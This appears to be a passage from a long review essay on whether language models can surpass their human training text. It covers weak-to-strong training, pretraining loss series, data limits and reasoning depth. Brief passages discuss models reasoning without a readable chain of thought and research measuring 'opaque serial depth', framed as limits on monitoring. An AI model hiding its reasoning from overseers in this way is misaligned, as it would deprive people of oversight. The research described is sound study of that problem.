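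| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level teacher | About half |
| The same, with extra training that rewards the student's confidence in its own answers | Nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the weakest teachers, over 40% when the teacher was nearly as large as the student |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% |

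Some of this gain could come from averaging out the teacher's random mistakes. But averaging alone would not explain why larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones did. Burns and colleagues think strong models already understand the tasks from pretraining, so the labels mainly show them which ability to use.

The gain also depended on not training for too long. With unlimited labels, the student should learn to copy the teacher perfectly, mistakes included, and the gain should disappear. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had seen all the labels once. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap on the language questions, but finding that moment requires the correct answers.

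Burns and colleagues note that their strong models were pretrained on plenty of good human work, which may have made it unusually easy for them to do better than a weak teacher. This limitation matters a great deal for the imitation ceiling. An ability beyond any human's might be harder to draw out, because the training text would contain no direct examples of it.

Later work supports the idea that the ability has to come from pretraining. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested hundreds of saved copies of two families of language models from different points in their pretraining. Only the later copies beat their teachers, and the change was fairly sharp. The researchers also proved, in a simplified mathematical model, that the student improves at first and then levels off at a limit set by the teacher's systematic errors.

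Better training methods can recover much more of the gap. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a pair of small models and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five more days developing their own methods and recovered 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. The best of these methods also recovered 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding.

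The gain did not carry over to a larger model. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, and the improvement was half a point, within the noise. They suspect they questioned the base model too crudely to draw out its knowledge.

### An ability without a teacher

In these experiments, the ceiling is whatever the strong model does after training on correct answers, so even a perfect score would not show that it had passed human level. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, chose a task where the model was better than people. The task was to pick the man's post from two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman. Five people averaged 60 percent on a sample of 100 examples, where guessing would give 50.

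The researchers gave the model no answers. A search procedure tried out sets of labels for all the examples. It favoured sets in which the model could predict each label from the others, and rejected contradictions, such as labelling each of two posts as more likely than the other to be by a man. If a model can detect a consistent difference between men's and women's posts, the labels that follow that difference will be the easiest for it to predict. This method reached 80 percent, the same as using correct answers. Prompting with labels from people did not bring out the model's full ability.

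This is good evidence that the model has a latent ability greater than that of the people who might have supervised it. But the human sample was small, and few people practise this task, so a person who studied thousands of blog posts might do much better.

The method finds only distinctions that the model already treats as important. In another test, the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to pick the better poem. The model did no better than guessing. Nothing in its pretraining linked the sun to quality, so it could not infer the rule.

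### Trained writers against fine-tuned models

Correct answers are harder to define for fiction, where many people expect imitation to produce only bland averages. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, had 28 writers, nearly all from leading creative writing programmes in the United States, compete with language models. Each passage had to be 200 to 450 words long and in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Alice Munro or Kazuo Ishiguro. The writers received 20 excerpts from the author, a description of the style and a summary of what the new passage should contain. They had no time limit and earned $75 per passage.

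GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro first received the same instructions as the writers. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 of the living authors. They cut each book into passages, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each, and trained it to turn the descriptions back into the author's prose. They excluded the passage that the writers had to imitate.

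The 28 writers served as expert judges, though never of their own work, alongside 131 ordinary readers. None of them knew which passages came from a model. Three experts and five ordinary readers judged each pair, and the majority decided:

| Share of pairs in which judges preferred the human writer | Prompted models (150 pairs) | Fine-tuned GPT-4o (90 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, quality of writing | 82.7% | 37.8% |
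| Experts, closeness to the author's style | 72.0% | 18.9% |
| Ordinary readers, quality of writing | 44.0% | 31.1% |
| Ordinary readers, closeness to the author's style | 52.7% | 20.0% |

The experts' judgments of quality deserve more weight than those of the ordinary readers, who agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance. The experts at first strongly preferred the human writers, but then preferred the fine-tuned model in 62 percent of pairs.

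The models beat trained writers who were imitating acclaimed authors. Chakrabarty and Dhillon left the original passages out of the quality comparison because the judges might have recognised them or found them online, so the study doesn't show whether the models could beat the acclaimed authors themselves. The test also barely measures skill with plot or structure, which hardly matter in a passage of 450 words.

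The study also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from ability the model already had. Fine-tuning used, on average, 583 times as many tokens as the prompts, so GPT-4o may have learned much that was new to it about each author. Chakrabarty and Dhillon suggest that fine-tuning may also have removed the clichés and overly ornamental language that made the prompted models' writing recognizable as AI-generated. That part of the gain would come from undoing habits that had masked the model's ability. In both cases the model was learning from better writers than the ones it beat, so the result is consistent with the claim that an imitator does no better than its sources.

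### The limits of asking

Asking a model for better work can get it to imitate its best source, combine skills that no single person has, or stop copying a weak teacher's mistakes. It can also draw out an ability that the people giving the instructions lack, as in the blog experiment. Each of these can raise the model's output well above the average of its training text, and sometimes above the level of the people checking it.

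Asking a model for better work cannot give it an ability that training did not build. A prompt that describes the writer as the world's greatest codebreaker does not enable a network to factor a 600-digit number. Nor can a prompt reveal the result of an experiment if nobody has run it and existing knowledge does not determine the result. Further training can add skills, but then the model is learning from new examples or, in reinforcement learning, from rewards.

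Sutskever's argument therefore depends on his starting condition that the base network is "smart enough". Asking a model to imagine a wise person is a sensible way to draw out insight beyond that of the writers it learned from, if pretraining has already given it that insight. Otherwise, the model can only describe the person as wise.

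## How prediction has improved since GPT-4

Sutskever's condition was that the base network be "smart enough", so it matters whether pretraining is still making networks smarter. The Trend claim is that these gains are shrinking because models are now nearly as skilled as the people who wrote their training text.

A slowdown could mean that the loss levels off, so that models stop getting much better at prediction, or that it keeps falling without bringing new abilities. People often mean one of these and cite evidence for the other. Until November 2026 there was little public evidence for either, because developers rarely published the losses of their base models.

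### What fading gains would look like

Under the loss formula, steady growth in compute removes a fixed percentage of the excess loss each year, so the yearly gains shrink even without a human limit. If b is −0.1 and compute quadruples every year, the excess falls by 13 percent a year. A loss that starts 0.40 above the floor then falls by 0.052 in the first year, 0.045 in the second and 0.039 in the third.

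Ordinary scaling therefore produces a curve that flattens gently. The Trend claim requires a curve that flattens faster than the formula predicts, at about the level where models match people. A steepening curve would count against the claim. It would also mean that developers had changed something besides spending a little more each year, since the formula describes a single training method.

### OpenAI's loss series

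Pachocki published OpenAI's figures on 22 November 2026. He thinks later training methods mostly make use of intelligence that pretraining has already produced, and he wants developers to use loss as a common measure and agree on limits to it. He thought publishing the figures was worthwhile even though it gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

The losses are averages per token, using natural logarithms, on code from OpenAI's own codebase. The table gives some of them, including several from a Chinese-language news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The last column is e^(−loss), the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the right tokens.

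| Base model of | Loss | Perplexity | Average probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 | 48% |

The differences are small per token, but they add up over a whole text. A compression program would need about 1,310 bits to store a 1,000-token file using GPT-4's predictions and about 1,100 using GPT-6.2 Astra's. OpenAI's models began producing major mathematical results at a loss of about 0.76.

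GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, was larger than GPT-4 and lowered the loss by about 0.034, less than half the 0.08 reduction between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Smaller steps are normal under the formula, but without compute figures from OpenAI, outsiders cannot tell whether this one was smaller than the formula predicts.

The series up to the end of 2025 was a good reason to believe the Trend claim. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 differed little from GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier.

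The loss then began to fall faster. Cotra and Denain of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, fitted the series with two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. In their fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. According to 机器之心, METR puts the plausible range for the speedup at roughly 4 to 10 times.

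The fit leaves out the unreleased model, which is plotted by the date OpenAI measured it. The other models are plotted by release date, which comes some time after pretraining ends. The unreleased model's loss is 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra's, or about ten weeks of progress at the 2026 rate. If OpenAI usually releases a model about ten weeks after pretraining ends, the unreleased model is on the steep line too.

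The steep line covers only nine months and a few models, so its exact slope is uncertain, but it clearly points down. The 0.15 fall in that time is larger than OpenAI's total gain between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.5.

### Why the curve was flat for so long

Part of the flat stretch may reflect what OpenAI chose to release. GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of 0.904, and o3 has a loss of 0.902, so the three models probably started from the same base model or very similar ones. When a company spends a year improving its post-training, its loss curve stays flat even if a bigger base model would have predicted better, as GPT-4.5 suggests it would have.

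Companies also have a commercial reason to keep models small, because smaller models cost less to run. Epoch AI calculated that, depending on how demand responds to quality, a developer might maximise profit by accepting a higher loss and training a smaller model on up to a hundred times more text than would minimise the loss.

Companies probably turned to reinforcement learning because it was a better investment at the time than scaling up pretraining. A defender of the Trend claim can point this out, but the returns to pretraining could still have been steady.

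Raschka, who has long argued that pretraining was "boring" but not reaching a plateau, would like to see the chart redrawn with training compute instead of date on the horizontal axis. That would be a much better test of the Trend claim, which is about how much each increase in compute improves prediction. A chart by date mixes this with decisions about how much compute to use.

### Anthropic's series

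Twelve days after Pachocki's post, Kaplan published the equivalent figures for Anthropic. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. The capability scores in the table come from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index, and all the figures are from 机器之心's reporting.

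| Model | Date | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

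The loss has been falling faster, but the figures show a milder change than the plunge in 2026 that 机器之心 describes. The loss fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by about 0.025 a year from there to Fable 5.2. The drop was sharper among Anthropic's unreleased models, whose loss went from 0.238 in August 2026 to 0.225 in November, or about 0.05 a year. That is about three times the early rate, compared with seven times at OpenAI.

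Still, Anthropic's curve doesn't level off either. The two companies used different training methods and test data, but for both, the loss was falling at least as fast in late 2026 as it did when their models were much weaker than capable people at most tasks. This is strong evidence against the first form of the Trend claim, that prediction itself stops improving.

### Why the loss fell faster

Anthropic attributes its progress to better methods. According to 机器之心, Kaplan says that algorithms have improved so quickly that the total compute used to train a model is now a much worse guide to its ability than its pretraining loss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, adds that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Kaplan thinks a developer could possibly stay at the frontier without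 exceeding that amount in any single training run, although it would still need enormous compute for experiments, synthetic data (text that models generate for training) and reinforcement learning.

If so, one of the best arguments for the Trend claim, that further gains will cost more than anyone can pay, no longer holds. The formula's steep increase in compute for each halving of the excess loss applies only to a developer who keeps using the same method. A new method that reaches the same loss with a tenth of the compute has the same effect as a tenfold increase in spending.

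The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a less impressive explanation, that developers now train their models on more code. The test text is code, so doubling its share of the training mix could greatly lower the measured loss without making the model any better at predicting letters or history books. Ivanov tested this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using 19 base models that anyone can download. He measured each model's loss on mixtures of code, web text and other material, all written after the models' training data ended. A model that predicted one mixture well usually predicted the others well too.

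That is reassuring, but it doesn't directly answer Ord. Ivanov's models ranged from 8 billion to about a trillion parameters, and that range is enough to produce a strong correlation because a much larger model predicts nearly everything better. If a company moved its training mix towards code between two models of similar size, the correlation might hardly change. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the same 13 losses on ordinary prose.

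Ord also suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it but accepts that it is possible, partly because OpenAI says its test set is small. Random error alone is probably not the cause. If the loss on single tokens varies by about 2 nats around its average, the error in the average is 2 divided by the square root of the number of tokens, so the test would have to be as small as about 200 tokens for the error to reach 0.15. A greater risk is that a small sample of one company's code is untypical.

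A change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens may also distort the comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published series may not correct for this. If the new system splits the same code into 5 percent fewer tokens, GPT-4's average loss per token would be 0.96 instead of 0.91, because the same total loss would be spread over fewer tokens. GPT-4o's improvement over GPT-4 would then be about 0.05, while the published figures show almost none.

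This correction would make pretraining look better in the years after GPT-4. Tokens could also explain the fall in 2026 only if OpenAI had started splitting the same code into about 19 percent more tokens, the opposite of its earlier change, and nothing suggests that it did.

A fixed test set also becomes easier for newer models as it ages. A model has to guess the function names in a programming library released after its training data ends, while a newer model has seen the library's documentation in training. The newer model then has a lower loss without being any better at programming. Ivanov avoided this by using only text more recent than every model in the comparison.

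### Is the training text still human?

Silver and Sutton wrote about progress from human data alone, but the newest base models may also be learning from text written by models. Kaplan lists synthetic data among the main uses of Anthropic's compute, and neither company has published how much of its pretraining text came from models. If AI-written code caused a large part of the fall in 2026, it would be weak evidence about how much models can still learn from what people wrote.

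The test text raises a similar problem. OpenAI's programming tools may have written some of its code, and a new model trained on similar output would predict such code easily. The size of either effect is unknown. Both would matter much less in a test on, say, newly published books by authors who had not used AI.

### What lower loss brings

In the second form of the Trend claim, loss keeps falling but the gains no longer turn into useful abilities. Comparing loss with capability scores could test this, but reinforcement learning also raises the scores. GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149 with about the same loss, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gap to reinforcement learning.

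Anthropic's figures have the same problem. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the capability score rose by 10.5 points while the loss stayed at 0.279. Between the unreleased models of August and November 2026, the score rose by the same amount while the loss fell from 0.238 to 0.225. The second gain may have come from better pretraining, better post-training or both, and the scores and losses alone are not enough to tell which.

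Improvements in loss and in measured abilities did not speed up together either. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that measured abilities began improving faster at about the time reasoning models arrived. OpenAI's loss barely moved in that period. Progress was steady on only one of Epoch's four measures, a programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools. 机器之心 reports METR's observation that OpenAI's loss began falling several times faster in 2026, but that its models' scores on the capability index did not speed up nearly as much.

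This mismatch is the best evidence for the second form of the Trend claim. If ability still improved with falling loss at the old rate, the index should have jumped. But there is no reason to expect that rate to stay fixed. Reinforcement learning has had a large effect on the benchmarks in the index, the 2026 fall in loss may come partly from code, and post-training methods may take time to make full use of a better base model.

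Ivanov tried to separate the two contributions statistically. He took the same 19 models, all of them reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted this equation, with the loss adjusted for differences in tokens:

capability score = constant + (weight × base model's loss) + (6.9 × years since the start).

The last term is the improvement among models whose base models predict equally well, 6.9 points a year (95 percent confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models as a whole improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress came with better prediction and the rest with no change in loss.

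The equation accounts for 90 percent of the variation in scores with only two variables, but it describes a correlation among a few models. Companies probably put more effort into post-training their largest models, so some of the improvement the equation attributes to lower loss would come from that effort. Ivanov is also unsure that the result applies to the leading closed models. Even so, the result is evidence that better prediction still matters.

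According to 机器之心's account, Kaplan acknowledges that OpenAI found its models could do more tasks without writing out a chain of thought as their loss fell. He treats this as a safety problem, because people can't monitor reasoning that a model doesn't write down. For the Trend claim, it is also some evidence in favour of pretraining, since a model that answers without writing out its reasoning depends on what its network can do internally.

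Nobody has a theory connecting particular losses to particular abilities. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, said of OpenAI's chart that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". Someone told in 2023 that a model would reach a loss of 0.76 could not have worked out that it would prove theorems.

### Why Anthropic objects to a limit on loss

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be, but he objects to Pachocki's proposal to base limits on it. His first reason is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. A limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

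His second reason, according to 机器之心, is that developers can easily raise the measured loss without making the final product worse. They might change how quickly the learning rate falls near the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or test the model on text in an unfamiliar format. Customers don't pay for pretraining loss, so a higher loss costs the company almost nothing.

If such choices can raise a model's loss without making it less capable, small differences between neighbouring models in the existing series mean little, and a temporary plateau may be an accident of training. But companies had no reason to inflate their figures before loss became a proposed limit, so the series published in 2026 are likely to be more trustworthy than any that companies would publish under such a limit.

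Kaplan's third concern is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards small base models with very heavy reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more dangerous. He would track capability scores after training as well as loss, and give outside evaluators access to unreleased models.

### How close is the floor?

Whether gains are fading depends on how far the loss is above the entropy floor, which nobody knows for OpenAI's code. The earlier estimate of a floor came from general text and doesn't apply to code. Assuming four characters per token, Kimi-K2-Base's loss of 0.638 bits per byte is about 1.8 nats per token, more than twice GPT-6.2 Astra's loss on OpenAI's code. Code is more regular than prose, so its floor must be lower.

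The same fall in loss can therefore look modest or nearly complete. The table shows three assumed floors, taking the fall from GPT-4 at 0.91 to the unreleased model at 0.732:

| Assumed floor | Share of GPT-4's excess loss already removed | Time to reach the floor at the 2026 rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 29% | 2.8 years |
| 0.5 | 43% | 1.5 years |
| 0.7 | 85% | 10 weeks |

If the floor is 0.7, OpenAI's models already predict this text almost as well as any model could. The loss cannot keep falling by 0.156 a year, because it would reach zero in under five years, and no model can predict every choice the programmers made. The curve will flatten again, probably within a few years, whether or not there is a human limit.

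It is also unclear where "human level" is on the curve. Nobody has published results from programmers playing Shannon's guessing game on OpenAI's code. If human level means people's skill at prediction, models probably passed it before GPT-3.5, given how badly people did against GPT-2 on web text, and the models' loss kept falling afterwards. If it means people's skill at writing code, no single point on the curve corresponds to it, because a model with a given loss can be good at some programming problems and bad at others.

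### Running out of text

A shortage of text could also slow progress, and people often confuse this problem with the imitation ceiling. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the stock of public, human-written text good enough for training was equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Llama 3.1 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about a twentieth of the central estimate. Epoch AI gave an 80 percent chance that developers would use up the stock between 2026 and 2032.

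The date when the stock of human text runs out depends on how developers train. A model should have about one parameter for every 20 tokens to get the lowest loss, so 300 trillion tokens would suit a model with 15 trillion parameters. Epoch AI expected training runs to reach that scale in 2028. Companies that prefer smaller models use more text for the same compute. If they trained on 5 times the ideal amount of text, the stock would last until 2027. If they trained on 100 times the ideal amount, it would have run out in 2025.

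An earlier forecast by Epoch AI, made in 2022, wrongly predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. Epoch AI revised the estimate after other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages could be better training material than books and scientific papers, which made the supply about five times larger. Researchers also found that a model can train on the same text several times without much harm, which increased the effective supply by another factor of two to five.

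Anthropic's compute figures suggest that the shortage is less pressing than it seemed from the forecast. Epoch AI calculated that training optimally on all 300 trillion tokens would take 5 × 10^28 operations, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than a five-hundredth of that. The optimal amount of text should grow with the square root of compute, so a model trained with a five-hundredth of the compute needs about 1/22 as much text, or roughly 13 trillion tokens. Anthropic may well use several times more than that to keep its models small, but it would still be far from the limit.

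Running out of text would not stop progress at once. Hoffmann and colleagues describe loss as the floor plus two terms, one that shrinks as the model gets larger and one that shrinks as the text grows. A developer with no more text can still reduce the first term by adding parameters. Epoch AI estimates that this could be equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in compute. After that, the loss would level off above the floor because the second term would no longer shrink.

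This plateau would look exactly like a human ceiling on a chart, but its cause would be a shortage of text. A model trained on the few surviving books of an ancient language would have too little text, however brilliant the writers were. By contrast, the ChessFormer limited to games by players rated up to 1500 had plenty of data, and more games from the same players would probably not have helped it.

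A developer could tell the two apart by adding new text of the same quality. If the model improves, it was short of text, but if only better text helps, the limit came from the writers. The two are harder to separate when the best writing runs out first, as Sutton says has partly happened, because a developer who wants more text then has to accept worse text.

Epoch AI expects developers to find a way to keep improving models once human text runs short, and names three options: learning more from each token, generating synthetic text, and using other kinds of data such as video. All three would ease a shortage of text, but they would affect the imitation ceiling differently. Learning more from each token brings a model closer to the limit of what the existing text can teach, but doesn't raise that limit. Synthetic text adds something new only if a check, such as running a program or verifying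 a proof, separates the model's good attempts from its bad ones. Video can contain facts that no one has written down.

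## Does a larger model know more or reason better?

A base model can lower its loss by learning more facts or by reasoning better, and the published averages do not separate the two. The difference matters for the Trend claim because, if larger models only add facts, their gains on hard problems could fade near human level while the loss kept falling. Many people concluded from GPT-4.5 that larger models know more but do not reason more deeply. OpenAI described GPT-4.5 as its largest and most knowledgeable model when it came out in February 2025. It knew more than GPT-4o, but a much smaller model trained with reinforcement learning easily beat it at competition mathematics.

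### Telling breadth from depth

Breadth is how much a model knows across fields, and a tester can measure it by asking for rare facts. OpenAI's SimpleQA, for example, has more than 4,000 short questions, each with one undisputed answer.

Depth is how many dependent reasoning steps a model can carry through correctly. Steps are dependent when each one needs the result of the one before. Suppose a ball lies under one of three cups and a list describes a series of swaps. Each swap is a step, and a tester can lengthen the list until the model finds the ball only half the time. If the model gets each swap right with probability p and a single mistake ruins the answer, then

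chance of solving a problem with d steps = p^d.

A model that gets 97 percent of single steps right has about an even chance of getting 23 steps in a row right. At 99 percent, it has the same chance of getting about 69 in a row right, so a small gain in reliability triples the number of steps it can chain together at even odds.

A model with more breadth can appear to have more depth. To name the river that runs through the birthplace of a certain chemist's teacher, a model must link three facts. A model that knows each fact with probability 0.6 answers 22 percent of such questions, and one that knows each with probability 0.9 answers 73 percent, even if it is no better at linking facts. A test of depth alone includes every necessary fact in the question, as the cup problem does.

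The tester also has to decide whether the model may write out a chain of thought before it answers, because the same model can have very different reasoning depths with and without one.

### What text teaches easily

Next-token prediction favours breadth because text usually states a fact in full. The sentence "Gallium melts at about 30 °C" contains everything a network needs to learn that fact. Text also combines the knowledge of millions of specialists. Someone who read 300 tokens a minute for eight hours a day would read about 2.6 billion tokens in 50 years. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 15 trillion tokens, more than 5,000 times as many, so a model that retains even a small part of them knows more than any one person.

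Human text records reasoning less completely than it records facts. For example, the textbook proof that x² approaches 9 as x approaches 3 often opens by setting a quantity δ to the smaller of 1 and ε/7, where ε is the error the proof has to stay within. The 7 is there because x + 3 is less than 7 whenever x is within 1 of 3. The writer worked this out on scratch paper and then moved the result to the top. A model predicting the proof from left to right has to produce the 7 before any of the reasoning that explains it.

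Failed attempts are even rarer in print. A mathematician who tries four approaches and publishes only the fifth appears to have been right the first time. A model trained on such papers gets little practice noticing that an approach has failed and trying another, which is a large part of solving an unfamiliar problem.

Some text includes the steps that lead to a result, such as worked solutions in textbooks, arguments on forums and the edit histories of programs. Base models can write a chain of thought because they were trained on text like this, but there may not be enough of it for every kind of problem. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) treats the chain of thought as scratch space and notes that training a model to use it takes rich data specific to the task. To try to avoid that need, the paper trains models on final answers alone to form their own intermediate steps, as internal numbers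 instead of words. One task is to decide whether a path connects two points in a network of links, which the models could not do without intermediate computation.

A model can learn multi-step reasoning by imitation when the steps are written out in its training text. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek took a base model with 32 billion parameters and trained it to predict reasoning written by DeepSeek's much larger model, R1. The smaller model then solved about 73 percent of the problems on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students. When DeepSeek instead trained the same base model with reinforcement learning, without written reasoning to imitate, it solved just under half. However, R1 got its ability largely from reinforcement learning, so the useful steps did not come from human writing.

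### How many steps fit in one pass

A network calculates in layers, and each layer works on the results of the layers before it. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, so it has only 126 sequential steps to calculate the next token, however long the question is. Adding more units to each layer lets the network do more at once, such as recalling many facts, but does not add steps.

Writing tokens before answering adds stages of computation, because each pass can read the token that the previous pass produced. If Llama writes 1,000 tokens before answering, the longest sequence of dependent stages grows from 126 to about 126,000. The model can write down an intermediate result and start the next step from it.

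*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a measure of this called opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest calculation a model can do without passing through steps that people can read. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, wrote a program that computes an upper limit on this depth for any network and ran it on the company's Gemma 3 models. They also found that mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters, probably have less serial depth than models that use all of them. A developer can therefore add many parameters, and the facts they hold, without adding steps.

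Serial depth has grown slowly. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) calculated a version of the measure for open-weight models and found that it closely followed the number of layers, with some exceptions. Prompting and ordinary reinforcement learning do not change it, because it depends on the network's design rather than what the network has learned.

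One reason for the slow growth is that the number of parameters is roughly proportional to the number of layers times the square of their width. If a developer increases the number of layers and their width by the same factor, a model with ten times as many parameters has only about 2.2 times as many layers.

These figures are upper limits on reasoning in one pass. A model can fall well short of them, or find shortcuts that reduce the number of steps a problem needs. Adding eight numbers one at a time takes seven dependent steps, but adding them in pairs, then adding the resulting sums in pairs, takes three. A model that remembers that 17 × 23 is 391 doesn't need to calculate it. Some problems, including long sequences of cup swaps, have few shortcuts.

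Many popular tests need very little depth. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) tested models with either room for a 2,048-token chain of thought or too few tokens to write out their reasoning. On MMLU, an exam covering dozens of subjects, and ARC, a set of school science questions, the models scored between 68 and 95 percent with a limit of 32 tokens. Writing 32 tokens takes 32 passes through the model rather than one, but it leaves almost no room for working. High scores on such tests are therefore mostly evidence of breadth.

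Models also seem to do much of the serial work on hard problems as they write, rather than solving them in one pass and then writing up the solution. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tested whether a model's internal activity at the start of a chain of thought could predict the chain's length, as it should if the model already had a plan. For most tasks the correlation was low or unstable. It was high for two tasks, but in those the amount of reasoning grows with the length of the question, so the correlation could reflect question length rather than a plan.

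Writing does not remove every limit. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Yiu, 2026) tested 12 models on problems that, like the cup swaps, require keeping track of something that changes at each step. Without tools, the models' accuracy fell to 50 percent between 19 and 31 steps, which corresponds to getting about 96 to 98 percent of single steps right in the formula above. Yiu's model of the errors includes a term that grows with the square of the number of steps, so accuracy falls faster than the simple formula predicts. If a model is at 50 percent after 25 steps, the simple formula puts it at 25 percent after 50, but it would be at 6 percent if the squared term were the only one.

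On one of Yiu's tests, models that could use tools scored 76 to 94 percent, compared with 17 to 42 percent for written reasoning alone. Training on worked solutions of the ideal length added less than 3 points, which Yiu takes as support for a limit set by the network's design, though too little training could also explain the small gain. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, notes that some models now keep improving with far more computation per problem than they used in training, so limits measured on one generation of models may not hold for the next.

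### Does reasoning first improve prediction?

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that, according to Pachocki's post, chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce the perplexity a model achieves. One might have expected it to improve text prediction, since it makes models much better at hard problems.

The remark could just describe the measurement. OpenAI's series scores base models, which predict each token directly, so later improvements in written reasoning cannot affect the figure. The more interesting reading is that reasoning before each guess would not help a model predict the next token.

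Reasoning cannot help predict most tokens, so even a large gain on the few that depend on it barely changes the average loss.

Reasoning can also make a model overconfident, which the loss punishes heavily. Take an answer key in which every answer is true or false. One model guesses at once, is right 60 percent of the time and gives its guesses a probability of 0.6. Another reasons first and is right 80 percent of the time, but gives every conclusion a probability of 0.99:

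| | Right answers | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses at once | 60% | 0.67 |
| Reasons first | 80% | 0.93 |

The second model is clearly more capable but has the higher loss. If it gave its conclusions a probability of 0.8 instead, its loss would fall to 0.50.

overfeed.news gives no measurements with the remark, so it is weak evidence on its own. But the arithmetic makes it plausible, and it fits the idea that ordinary text rewards a model only slightly for carrying out long chains of reasoning. Pretraining would then push a model towards depth much less strongly than towards breadth, without ruling out some gains in both.

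### GPT-4.5's profile

GPT-4.5 is a useful test because OpenAI got most of its improvement from size. Its engineers had aimed for another tenfold increase in scale after GPT-4. OpenAI did not train it to produce a long chain of thought before answering, as it had trained o1 and o3-mini, although GPT-4.5 can still write out steps as part of its answer. At launch OpenAI published these scores:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high effort) |
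|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, short questions about facts | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science, four options | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |

Knowledge and reasoning are different abilities, and a model can have a lot of one and little of the other. The small reasoning model o3-mini knew very few of the facts in SimpleQA, far fewer than GPT-4.5, but it solved about 26 of the 30 mathematics problems, against GPT-4.5's 11. The two models were much closer on GPQA, which requires both specialist knowledge and some reasoning.

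GPT-4.5's scores suggest that it gained depth as well as breadth. It scored 24 points higher than GPT-4o on facts and 27 points higher on competition mathematics (AIME), where it solved about 11 problems to GPT-4o's 3. AIME problems rarely depend on obscure facts, so breadth alone is unlikely to explain the gain. People were disappointed because they compared GPT-4.5 with o3-mini, but the relevant comparison for the effect of size is with GPT-4o.

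The size of each gain is uncertain. OpenAI built SimpleQA mostly from questions that GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 had answered wrongly, which lowers GPT-4o's score and exaggerates GPT-4.5's gain. GPT-4.5 also had newer post-training than GPT-4o, which may explain some of its improvement in mathematics.

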